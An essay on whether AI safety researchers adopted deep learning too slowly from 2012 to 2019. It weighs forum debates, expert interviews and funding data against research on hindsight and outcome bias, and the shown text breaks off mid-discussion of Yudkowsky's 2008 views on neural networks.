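# Did AI safety researchers turn to deep learning too slowly? Judging the years 2012 to 2019 without hindsight

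## The charge of slowness and the reply

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. It trains neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple numerical units, on large amounts of data. The network makes a guess, a training procedure measures the error and slightly changes the strengths of the connections between the units, and the cycle repeats many times. The network learns to recognise a cat or finish a sentence through this training, without anyone writing rules for the task, and engineers often cannot tell from the resulting numbers how it does it. In 2012 deep learning was one of several approaches to AI, and it was an open question whether it could ever lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do.

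A small group of researchers and funders was already worried about general AI at that time. They feared that a system more capable than people might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and they wanted to solve this problem, now called alignment, before anyone built such a system. In 2012 the safety field had a few dozen people at most. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical safety groups, only four of which date from before 2013. One of the four is a single academic, and another, DeepMind, is an AI company that built its safety team later. McAleese estimates that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025.

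The main early organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its best-known line of research was agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents. MIRI's researchers asked, for instance, how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and when two programs that can read each other's code can count on each other to cooperate. They meant the answers to hold whatever technology people used to build AI, so the work did not require neural networks.

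Safety research has since shifted toward deep learning systems. This shift, the turn for short, has gone a long way: most technical safety researchers now work on the behaviour of actual models, and McAleese records MIRI's agent foundations group as closed in 2024. Critics say that the turn came too late. Defenders reply that nobody could have known in time whether deep learning would lead to general AI. Three dates serve as reference points for the dispute:

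- 2012: a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go.
- 2019: the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network that could write passable paragraphs on many subjects.

### An exchange in December 2021

In December 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, Jacob Cannell wrote that MIRI had "bet heavily against connectivism/DL, and lost on that bet just as heavily". (DL is deep learning; connectivism, more often called connectionism, is the view that intelligence can arise from networks of simple units.) He was commenting on *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), a blog post that Rob Bensinger of MIRI had mostly drafted for friends in 2018. One of Bensinger's reasons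 for hope was that people had not tried very hard to find approaches unlike MIRI's. Cannell, who by his own account had been arguing for a neural-network view of AI on the same forum since 2010, read this as a dismissal of existing work, such as research on machines that infer what people want from how they behave. He added that agent foundations might still have been a good investment for the world, even with a low probability of success.

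Bensinger objected that his post had not mentioned deep learning at all, but he conceded the charge in two respects. First, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and most prominent thinker, had not predicted before the boom that neural networks would be a big deal. He had expected some other approach, neither connectionist nor old-fashioned symbolic AI, to reach milestones such as mastering Go. Second, MIRI's researchers thought that deep learning of the current kind could not be aligned, so they tried to find approaches to AI that would be easier to align. They expected to fail but thought the possible gain justified the attempt.

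Bensinger disputed how much these concessions matter. He wrote that MIRI would lose the argument that counts only if it were wrong to believe that deep networks are too opaque to align. Its researchers were as pessimistic about that in 2021 as ever, and he asked Cannell how things could go well if the first general AI came out of machine learning as it then stood.

Cannell agreed, at least in part, that nobody could align deep learning systems with high certainty, but he thought an approximate method was within reach. He suggested training systems inside closed simulations, which limit what the systems can do, and working out how human brains produce empathy and altruism in order to imitate the mechanism. He thought this fallback deserved emergency priority even if the risk of catastrophe from deep learning were only 1 per cent. Bensinger thought the plan would take far too long. He expected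 that after the first general AI, people would have at most a few years to stop someone from destroying the world with the technology. When Cannell guessed that Bensinger must therefore consider copying human empathy much harder than building general AI by deep learning, Bensinger said this sounded right.

By this point the two men were arguing about whether work on neural networks would have been of any use, and no longer about who had foreseen what. Bensinger's reply fairly answers anyone who thinks the success of deep learning refutes MIRI's pessimism about aligning it, because a technology can succeed commercially and remain opaque. It is a weaker defence of how MIRI spent its time. If the technology most likely to arrive is also very hard to align, that is on the face of it a reason to start on it early, unless such work is close to hopeless or a more tractable kind of AI has a real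 chance of arriving first. MIRI's bet depended on at least one of these being true.

Another participant in the thread questioned whether MIRI's choice of research showed what it believed about deep learning. Someone who expected the boom might still have chosen agent foundations because neural networks looked harder to align than other kinds of AI, because formal work looked like the best way to resolve basic confusions, or because few others were doing it. Cannell mostly accepted these reasons but called them post-hoc, and asked for documents, ideally from 2010 or earlier, in which MIRI's leaders said that deep learning was about to take off. The other participant offered none and recalled old posts by Yudkowsky suggesting that he had at least failed to predict the boom, but added that this was different from confidently predicting that it would not happen.

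### What seventeen experts named as mistakes

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports a broader set of complaints. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them, among other things, what big mistakes their community had made or was still making. Nine were concerned about overreliance on abstract theoretical argument, especially in the writings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eight found the field too insular. Four thought its members deferred too readily to a few leading figures, and three said it had underrated public outreach and policy.

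Slowness to take up deep learning is not among McLean's main themes. The closest complaint came from four respondents, who said that past research had been too theoretical and not experimental enough. Two of them pointed to MIRI's reliance on idealised models of agents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, for example, thought that the theory-only projects of the past "did not work that well". Evan Hubinger defended MIRI, saying that much of this theoretical work was done when researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. He now considered experiments the best work available, but said they had looked "way less good three, four years ago", or roughly 2019 to 2021 given the date of the interviews.

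Hubinger's defence can be checked, because it depends on what experiments the models of 2016 or 2019 would have allowed. Defenders who rely on it also concede that researchers should move to experiments once the models are good enough, which leaves only the date in dispute.

Five of the 17 respondents thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, three companies that people concerned about AI safety had helped to found. This is nearly the opposite of the charge of slowness, since on this view parts of the field were involved with deep learning too closely and too soon. McLean warns against reading the numbers as a poll, because the sample was not representative and respondents may have agreed with themes they did not raise. Nobody from MIRI, which drew much of the criticism, took part to answer it. McLean approached some of its staff, but none was available.

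### Four claims in one phrase

"Too slow" can mean that safety researchers made a wrong forecast, divided their effort wrongly, or reacted late to evidence, or that the result was bad. People who make the charge tend to switch between these meanings without saying so, as Cannell does in the sentence about a lost bet. But any one of these claims can be true while the rest are false, and the evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on another.

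To show that a forecast was wrong, a critic needs statements made before the event, preferably with probabilities attached, so Cannell was right to ask for documents from 2010. Someone who called deep learning a dead end was mistaken, but its later success doesn't show that someone who gave it a one in five chance of leading to general AI was. The critic also needs to compare the forecast with what other informed people thought at the time, because an error that nearly every expert shared is little evidence about the safety field in particular. Research choices are poor evidence of belief, for the reasons given in the thread.

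The division of effort is a separate question from the forecast, because sensible people do not put all their effort into the most likely outcome. At the same odds of one in five, a forecast of "probably not" was reasonable, but a field that assigned nobody to deep learning would be hard to defend. A project with one chance in ten of success is also a better bet than one with an even chance if its payoff is more than five times as large. Bensinger used this form of argument for agent foundations, and Cannell was willing to entertain it. Evidence for or against a division of effort has to cover the odds as they looked at the time, what each kind of work could have achieved, and how many people were already doing it. Cannell's view that nobody can make rockets safe without first mastering aerospace engineering is relevant to this question, as is Hubinger's point about the lack of suitable models.

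Whether a charge against one organisation extends to the field depends on who else was working in it. A group that specialises in mathematics may be right to do so if others work on neural networks. If no others exist, the fault may lie with funders and with the people who never joined. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all the work in 2014, on $1.75 million between them. The Oxford institute mostly studied large strategic questions, and MIRI's technical agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning. A complaint about MIRI's agenda in 2014 is therefore close to a complaint about the whole field's technical research that year.

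By 2016, AI Impacts estimates, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes and together spent about $6.6 million. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows, but its budget of $1.75 million was only about a quarter of the total. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had arrived at the very end of the year, and the figure for OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's deep learning laboratory, was 0.5 to 1.5. The industry figures are rough and based on conversations. Even so, they show that several employers were paying people to work on the safety of machine learning, though still very few.

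Whether researchers reacted late depends on when the evidence appeared, when they changed what they were doing, and how long such a change takes with reasonable diligence. Any delay should be measured from the evidence. A researcher who saw no promise in neural networks in 2010, but took note of the ImageNet result in 2012 and had changed direction by 2014, forecast badly but reacted well. Any judgment should also allow for practical delays. AI Impacts, for example, assumed that recipients of the 2015 research grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, spent nothing until 2016, because money takes months to pass through a university.

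Much of the visible movement came in 2016. Under that year, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out practical research problems in machine learning, along with the growth of OpenAI's safety work and the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic research centre. Whether 2016 was prompt or late depends on how much the evidence from 2012 to 2015 should have changed researchers' priorities. In February 2017, without knowing how deep learning would turn out, AI Impacts noted that MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project and recommended, for the sake of diversity, developing more lead researchers to carry the *Concrete Problems* agenda forward.

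The claim that the result was bad is the easiest to make but the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing both how things went and how they would have gone had the field turned earlier. A bad result also doesn't prove that the decision was bad. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, the MIRI employee Duncan Sabien, speaking only for himself, called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" while saying in the same sentence that it had produced essentially nothing. Those two judgments are consistent, although an employee's verdict on his own organisation carries limited weight.

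Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, observes in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that deep learning has brought AI much closer to general AI without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Anyone judging the field in 2026 knows this, but not which safety research will prove to have mattered. Ngo thinks that being right about the technology did not give people a defensible research strategy, and that their work with language models did much to speed up AI itself. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also become better aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In the comments on *What just happened* (2026), the opening post of Ngo's series, one reader says that technical safety work has become surprisingly good in the past few years. Ngo disagrees, citing recent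 incidents of autonomous hacking by AI systems, and puts his hopes in agent foundations as a way of aligning neural networks. An early contributor to agent foundations replies that it has little connection to the AI now under development, and is "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy.

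## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement, and what corrects it

Everyone who now judges the choices safety researchers made in 2012 knows that deep learning went on to succeed. Psychologists have found that such knowledge can distort judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it, which makes a critic misjudge how likely deep learning was to succeed given what was known in 2012. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by what the decider could know, which can lead even a critic who has those odds right to condemn a reasonable choice.

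### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff was the first to study hindsight bias experimentally. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), he describes giving students a passage of about 150 words on a little-known war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some facts in the passage favoured the British and others favoured the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war in the plains and learned caution only after sharp reverses.

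The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement or a stalemate with one. Fischhoff randomly divided 100 students into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage plus a sentence saying how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of these groups were told a false ending. All the students then used the passage to estimate how probable each ending had been, and rated how much each fact had mattered.

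Students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. False reports also raised estimates. The average chance given to a Gurkha victory was 38 per cent among students who had been led to believe it happened, compared with 21 per cent among those told no outcome.

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. He made 24 comparisons between students who had been told a given outcome and students who had been told none. In all 24, the students who had been told the outcome rated it as more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was greater for outcomes that had seemed improbable. If the average effect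 carried over unchanged to AI, someone who would have given deep learning a one in five chance of succeeding in 2012 would now think the evidence had supported about one in three.

The reported outcome also changed which facts the students thought important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Students who knew no ending rated it at 4.3, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A historian of deep learning has the same problem when choosing which 2012 papers to mention, because the historian knows what happened next.

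In a second experiment, 80 students read the cases with an outcome attached and tried to answer as they would have done without knowing it. Knowing the outcome still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In a third, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered. Those who had been told an outcome knew that the others had not, but their guesses for that outcome still averaged 8.7 points higher than the guesses of students who had been told none. The table gives the results for the Gurkha war. Each cell shows the average estimate of students who knew no ending, then that of students who believed the ending in that row had happened.

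| Ending | Own estimate (%) | Estimate "as if I had not known" (%) | Guess at other students' estimates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34 → 57 | 29 → 30 | 26 → 39 |
| Gurkha victory | 21 → 38 | 24 → 22 | 25 → 43 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32 → 48 | 35 → 32 | 30 → 27 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12 → 27 | 12 → 21 | 20 → 26 |

The middle column shows a much weaker effect than the other two, and two of its four endings showed a shift in the opposite direction. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error, and the other three cases in that experiment mostly showed the expected shift.

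The third experiment is the closest to the dispute over deep learning, because critics of the safety field are also judging what other people could see. The students had no reason to make the people they were judging look foolish, but they still assumed that those people had seen a pattern in the facts that the students themselves saw only because they knew the outcome.

Knowing the outcome can also distort people's memory of their own views. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The argument over deep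 learning also relies on memory, and one recollection of what was said about neural networks has already been retracted, in 2026.

Fischhoff considered whether some of the shift is just learning. Someone who has seen four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise their estimate of the chance of a Gurkha victory after hearing that the Gurkhas won a fifth. The success of deep learning is likewise good evidence about what neural networks can do, and nobody should ignore it when thinking about AI today. The mistake is to assume that people could have drawn the same conclusion before the evidence existed.

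### A mixed record of replication

Other researchers have since repeated the second experiment. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, lists three attempts in its atlas entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, one successful and two failed. The researchers report their results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

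The successful attempt was also the largest, with 890 people and a mean d of 0.60 (Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*). Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people judged how predictable the results of scientific studies were. That replication succeeded too, with 608 participants and a mean d of 0.40, according to FORRT's entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

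Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of d = 0.12, a fifth of the size Chen and colleagues had found. The reported 95 per cent interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12 as it normally would be, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Pinto (2024) also found no significant difference, according to FORRT, but the two reports may come from the same project. Both combined the replication with questions about depressive symptoms, and they state their main result in almost the same words.

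These failures cast doubt on the size of the effect in one kind of experiment, which psychologists call the hypothetical design, and on whether the effect appears in every population. In this design, people learn an answer and then estimate what they would have said without it. They have no stake in the matter and never held a view on it. The Nixon study used the memory design, in which people first commit to an answer and later try to recall it. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and remembers having guessed 80. Two failures in the hypothetical design are little evidence about this sort of mistake.

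A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of both kinds and found an average d of about 0.39, between the results of Chen's team and Seda's. Averages of published studies tend to be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Fischhoff's retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experimental and real-world settings, and mentions medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and safety engineering among the fields where it causes trouble. Fischhoff is well informed but hardly neutral, and he chose to summarise studies he especially likes. On this evidence, hindsight bias is real and usually modest, but we can't assume that a given critic has it or subtract a fixed amount from a critic's estimate.

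Under certain conditions, hindsight bias reverses. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim (2012) in which participants read about a fictional battle between Hutu and Tutsi forces, then estimated how likely the outcome would have seemed to a reader who did not know it. Participants who read that the Hutu had better discipline and won overestimated this likelihood. Those who read that the Tutsi won despite the Hutu's better discipline underestimated it. Pride can have a similar effect, because a person who made a bad decision has a reason to believe that nobody could have seen the result coming.

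Knowing the outcome can also distort the judgement of those who defend the safety field. A researcher who expected neural networks to fail, and was baffled when they succeeded, may now exaggerate how unforeseeable that success was. The claim that nobody could have foreseen it needs support from documents written at the time, just as the claim that everyone should have foreseen it does.

### Sound decisions with bad results

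Hindsight bias affects people's estimates of how likely an outcome was, but outcome bias can appear even when nobody disputes the odds. In five studies reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates rated other people's decisions about medical treatment or monetary gambles. The students knew the outcomes and understood that they had all the relevant information that had been available to the decision-maker. In the first study, 20 students rated 15 medical cases, some of which differed only in who made the decision and whether it ended well. They gave higher ratings to decisions that had ended well.

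Because twenty people are too few to measure an effect precisely, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one scenario with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The operation goes ahead. Each participant read either that it succeeded or that it failed, and rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

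When the man's physician made the decision, ratings averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the man made it himself, they averaged 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These are large effects, and every participant had to answer a question about the 8 per cent risk correctly before going on, but the result comes from a single scenario. No group rated the decision without hearing a result, so we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

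Most participants thought they should take the outcome into account when judging the decision. The average answers ranged from 4.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said they should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The effect that Aiyer and colleagues measured therefore comes partly from people who believe outcomes should count, and partly from people who believe they should not but are influenced by them anyway.

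The heart patient example also shows how the two biases differ. Suppose he dies. Hindsight bias would lead a colleague to say the risk must have been obvious, and closer to 30 per cent. A colleague with outcome bias might agree that the risk was 8 per cent and that the likely benefits were worth it, but still call the decision bad.

Suppose, similarly, that a funder in 2012 gave deep learning a one-in-five chance of leading to general AI, and so spent a fifth of a small budget on making it safe. One critic objects that the papers of 2012 already showed deep learning to be the likely winner. If the papers did not show this, the critic's objection is hindsight bias, which forecasts from the time can expose. Another critic accepts the one-in-five estimate but says all the money should have gone to deep learning safety because deep learning won. Forecasts from the time can't correct this mistake,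 because the critic already accepts the estimate. The answer to this critic is that a funder who doesn't know which approach will win may have good reason to divide the money.

### When a result is evidence about the decision

Judging decisions by their results is not always wrong. Hershey and Baron themselves asked in 1992 when it is justified, and criticised studies of the practice for failing to establish that it was a bias. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) objected that their criticism was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because good decisions lead to good results, a decision with a good result must have been good. He added that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether they are biased.

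Inferring the quality of a decision from its result is sound if good decisions succeed more often than bad ones, and if one allows for bad decisions that succeed by luck. Suppose half of all surgeons are careful and lose 10 per cent of their patients in some operation, while the careless half lose 30 per cent. After a death, the chance that the surgeon was careful falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent, because careless surgeons lose three patients for every one that careful surgeons lose. A family who knew nothing else would be right to think worse of the surgeon.

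The death is informative only because the family cannot see how the surgeon worked. An inspector with a full record showing that the surgeon did everything properly would learn nothing more about the surgeon's care from the death. Baron and Hershey's students were in the inspector's position, so they were wrong to judge by the result. The better the surviving record of what safety researchers knew and how they reasoned, the less the later success of deep learning should count in judging their decisions.

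Forecasts should be judged differently, by how much probability they gave to what then happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated this principle in *Hindsight bias* (2007), long before his own forecasts about neural networks became part of this dispute. If one person gave deep learning an even chance of success and another gave it 5 per cent, its success favours the first person's view of AI by ten to one. But an enthusiast who gives every new technique an even chance will also do well when one of them succeeds, so we need a longer record, including the techniques that failed, to tell good judgement from general enthusiasm.

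The rise of deep learning was also a single event that affected every project in the safety field at once. If ten researchers all expected something else, their mistakes are not ten independent pieces of evidence of bad judgement, especially if they had read the same books and talked mostly to each other.

### What reduces the distortion

Warning people about hindsight bias does almost nothing to reduce it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had decided not to hire a watchman for its drawbridge. The instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of the people given only the information the city had, 76 per cent thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those also told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent.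 A third group was told of the flood and explicitly instructed to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 per cent of them found the city negligent. Fischhoff also concludes in his retrospective that warnings have no discernible effect.

Making people explain how things could have gone otherwise works better. In their 1977 experiments, Slovic and Fischhoff found that having people explain the result that had not occurred reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Fischhoff compares looking back from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost. Explaining the other result helps people see some of those places again. But when Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people for ten ways an event could have ended differently, instead of two, they found the task hard and concluded that the real ending had been even more inevitable.

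Outcome bias can be reduced in a similar way. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and others (2016), who reduced it by drawing attention to what the decision-makers had intended before anyone judged them. For the safety field, this means reading the reasons given in a research plan before looking at how the research turned out.

Yudkowsky's own remedy is to write predictions down in advance. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how expected results seem afterwards, in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* They surveyed 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences, some of whom had preregistered their studies, meaning that they had recorded their questions and analysis plans before seeing the results. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that preregistration was unrelated to how expected the results seemed (a correlation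 of −0.01). Blank and Kieslich's team had not foreseen this, and now suspects that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

The finding weakens the case for dated forecasts less than it may seem to. The study relied on researchers' own reports of their expectations and did not assign anyone to preregister, so other differences between the groups could have hidden an effect. More importantly, a written forecast is useful even if its author's feelings never change, because other people can read it. Dated forecasts are weak as historical evidence for other reasons. Few people in 2012 wrote down probabilities for deep learning, and those who did were not typical. Later writers are also more likely to quote a forecast that came true, so anyone using old forecasts also has to look for the forgotten ones.

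Courts have dealt with this problem for longer than psychologists have. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), cited in Schachtman Law's *Hindsight Bias*, the US Supreme Court told judges to assess a defence lawyer's conduct from the lawyer's perspective at the time. This requires judges to ignore the outcome, but the drawbridge experiment gives little reason to expect that telling them to do so will work by itself.

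The business judgment rule of American company law goes further. When shareholders sue over a decision that lost money, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders overturn that presumption, the court does not ask whether the decision was wise, so the judge does not have to try to ignore the known loss. Hindsight can still affect how much information the judge thinks would have been enough. The rule also protects many poor decisions by honest people, which its defenders accept because they want directors to take risks. Under such a rule, MIRI's researchers would be judged on whether they examined the case for neural networks and had honest reasons for working on something else. This could clear them of negligence, but it could not show that the field divided its effort well.

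A court without such protections can make serious mistakes. Six scientists and a former official met in the Italian city of L'Aquila in March 2009 and concluded that nobody could predict a major earthquake. One struck six days later and killed about 300 people, and in 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein and colleagues think the verdict was a likely case of hindsight bias. Hindsight may not fully explain it, since the prosecution also objected to reassuring statements made to the public. An appeal court cleared the six scientists in 2014.

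People can also blame hindsight too readily. One reader of Yudkowsky's post warned of a "bias-correction bias", the habit of assuming that a bias explains a criticism because it could. The reader's example was the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Organisations do make avoidable mistakes, and a critic who knows the outcome may still be right about them.

### Five questions for each date

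The remedies that work best make people reconstruct the past in detail. For the safety field, this can mean asking five questions about each of the years 2012, 2016 and 2019.

1. What was on record by then? Only documents from before the date count, and they have to include the evidence against deep learning. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Before it, the same signal is one of many, and they point in different directions. Later recollections are evidence about the date only where documents support them.

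2. What did informed outsiders think? People with relevant knowledge and no stake in the safety field provide a check on what a reasonable person could believe. Schools often teach that everyone in Europe saw the First World War coming. A reader of Yudkowsky's post points to a study by the historian Niall Ferguson, who found that bond prices before the war did not reflect a high chance of it, although investors stood to lose a great deal. For AI the nearest equivalents are surveys of researchers and the published views of experts who disagreed with one another. Outsiders can all be wrong together, so their opinion is a guide to what was reasonable and does not settle what was true.

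3. What range of probabilities does that support? A single figure would be false precision. As Fischhoff points out, nobody can refute the claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 per cent, or 98.6 per cent; the only estimate that the peace disproved is 100. The range should be wide enough to include what careful people on both sides believed. His results also suggest a simple test. If a verdict on the field depends on deep learning having had one chance in three, and would change at one in five, it depends on a difference no larger than the one hindsight typically produced in his experiments.

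4. What could have been done, and at what cost? An unlikely event can still justify precautions. In the simplest case a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event, multiplied by the harm that the precaution would prevent, is greater than its cost. At one chance in ten, work that costs one unit has to prevent more than ten units of harm if the event occurs. A critic does not have to show that deep learning was likely to succeed, then, but does have to name work that people could have done with the models and staff of the time, and say what they would have given up to do it. A field of a few dozen people could not add a project without taking someone off another.

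5. Would the same rule have worked for technologies that later failed? The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold, and there had been warnings about the seals. Yudkowsky argues that to prevent the accident without hindsight, engineers would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, at far greater cost than fixing one part. When a reader objected that some officials had been worried about an attack like that of 11 September, he asked which 50 other things they had been worried about. A rule for the safety field should therefore be one that people could have stated without knowing which technology would win, such as "assign a few researchers to any method that suddenly beats its rivals on a hard public test". The same rule has to be tried on methods such as the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from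 hand-written rules, which attracted heavy investment and then disappointed. A few false alarms would not discredit it if following it was cheap, but a rule that moved most of the field's researchers each time would have to be right much more often.

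## What Yudkowsky said about neural networks, and how it was remembered

Critics who call the safety field slow often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2023 he was warning audiences that AI companies using neural networks would at some point produce something smarter than humanity. Fifteen years earlier he had made fun of people who were excited about neural networks. His views in between are harder to establish, because he discussed many of them in short posts and comments that are now difficult to find. Some people have described those views from memory, and one of them later checked whether they had remembered correctly.

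### A recollection withdrawn

In late 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, described an old exchange with Yudkowsky in a Facebook group. As she remembered it, he said that symbolic AI, not deep learning, would lead to general AI. Symbolic AI consists of programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, such as statements in logic. Researchers often call its classic form "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. The writer dated the exchange to 2015 or 2016 in one comment and to about 2017 in another. She said she remembered it "so vividly" partly because she had taken part.

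She argued that if Yudkowsky had backed symbolic AI in 2016 and deep learning by 2023, he had reversed himself on a question central to his life's work, and she could find nowhere that he explained why. She saw this as part of a general reluctance to admit mistakes, and as a reason not to donate to MIRI, which was then holding a fundraiser.

Another forum user called the part about symbolic AI "made up" and quoted Yudkowsky's blog post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008), in which he wrote that GOFAI "will not yield general intelligence", even on a computer the size of the moon. The writer stood by her memory and suggested that Yudkowsky might have distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI or changed his mind after 2008. The other user asked her to find the exchange.

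On 18 January 2026 she added notes to at least four of her comments. She had looked up the old Facebook comments and found that she had misremembered "some important details" of exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger, whom she had not mentioned in her earlier comments. She now dated the exchanges to around 2016 to 2018 and asked readers to treat her recollections as "unreliable memory". She also crossed out the recollection in two of the comments.

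Her withdrawal means that nobody should rely on her memory for either of the views she had attributed to Yudkowsky. The exchanges still took place, and the withdrawal doesn't affect the 2008 post that the other user had quoted against her. Yudkowsky has since confirmed one of the views, that he doubted deep learning would get all the way to general AI. His 2008 post contradicts the other, that he favoured symbolic AI, and so does Bensinger's 2021 statement that Yudkowsky had expected some approach that was neither deep learning nor symbolic AI.

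An earlier post on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, gives a more cautious version of what appears to be the same memory. Its author, writing around 2023, recalled Yudkowsky doubting that neural networks were "the royal road to AGI", a phrase that the 2025 comments repeat. The author also thought Yudkowsky had leaned toward symbolic AI, but remembered this "less clearly". If the same person wrote the post and the comments, they had dropped that caveat within about two years.

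The false choice between neural and symbolic AI may have contributed to the error. Someone who sees only those two options will hear doubts about one as support for the other. Another forum user pointed out that many approaches lie between them, including programs that reason with probabilities, software that writes other software, and methods modelled on evolution.

A single error cannot show that this was hindsight bias. The forum writer misremembered another person's opinion, unlike the students in Fischhoff's Nixon study, who misremembered their own forecasts. Her error also made Yudkowsky look less foresighted than the record does, whereas people with hindsight bias typically credit others with more foresight than they could have had. Her low opinion of him may have contributed to the error, and so may ordinary forgetting over seven to nine years.

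The case shows that a confident memory of who said what about neural networks can be wrong in the detail that a criticism depends on. It does not show that critics in general misremember, and this critic checked her claim and corrected herself in public. Yudkowsky's defenders rely on memory too. One of them, who has followed his work since about 2003, recalls that he never said deep learning could not work, but that claim also needs to be checked against documents.

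### Cannot work, will not work soon, cannot be made safe

People on both sides often treat three claims about neural networks as one: that they cannot produce general AI, that they will not do so soon, and that nobody can make them safe if they do. Yudkowsky's record differs on each claim.

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. He explained that by this he meant "not yet succeeding", and added that no particular conclusion followed from that fact alone. He was mocking people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea when, in his view, they were repeating a successful marketing campaign from decades before. He did not say there that neural networks cannot work, and his mockery did not include a forecast.

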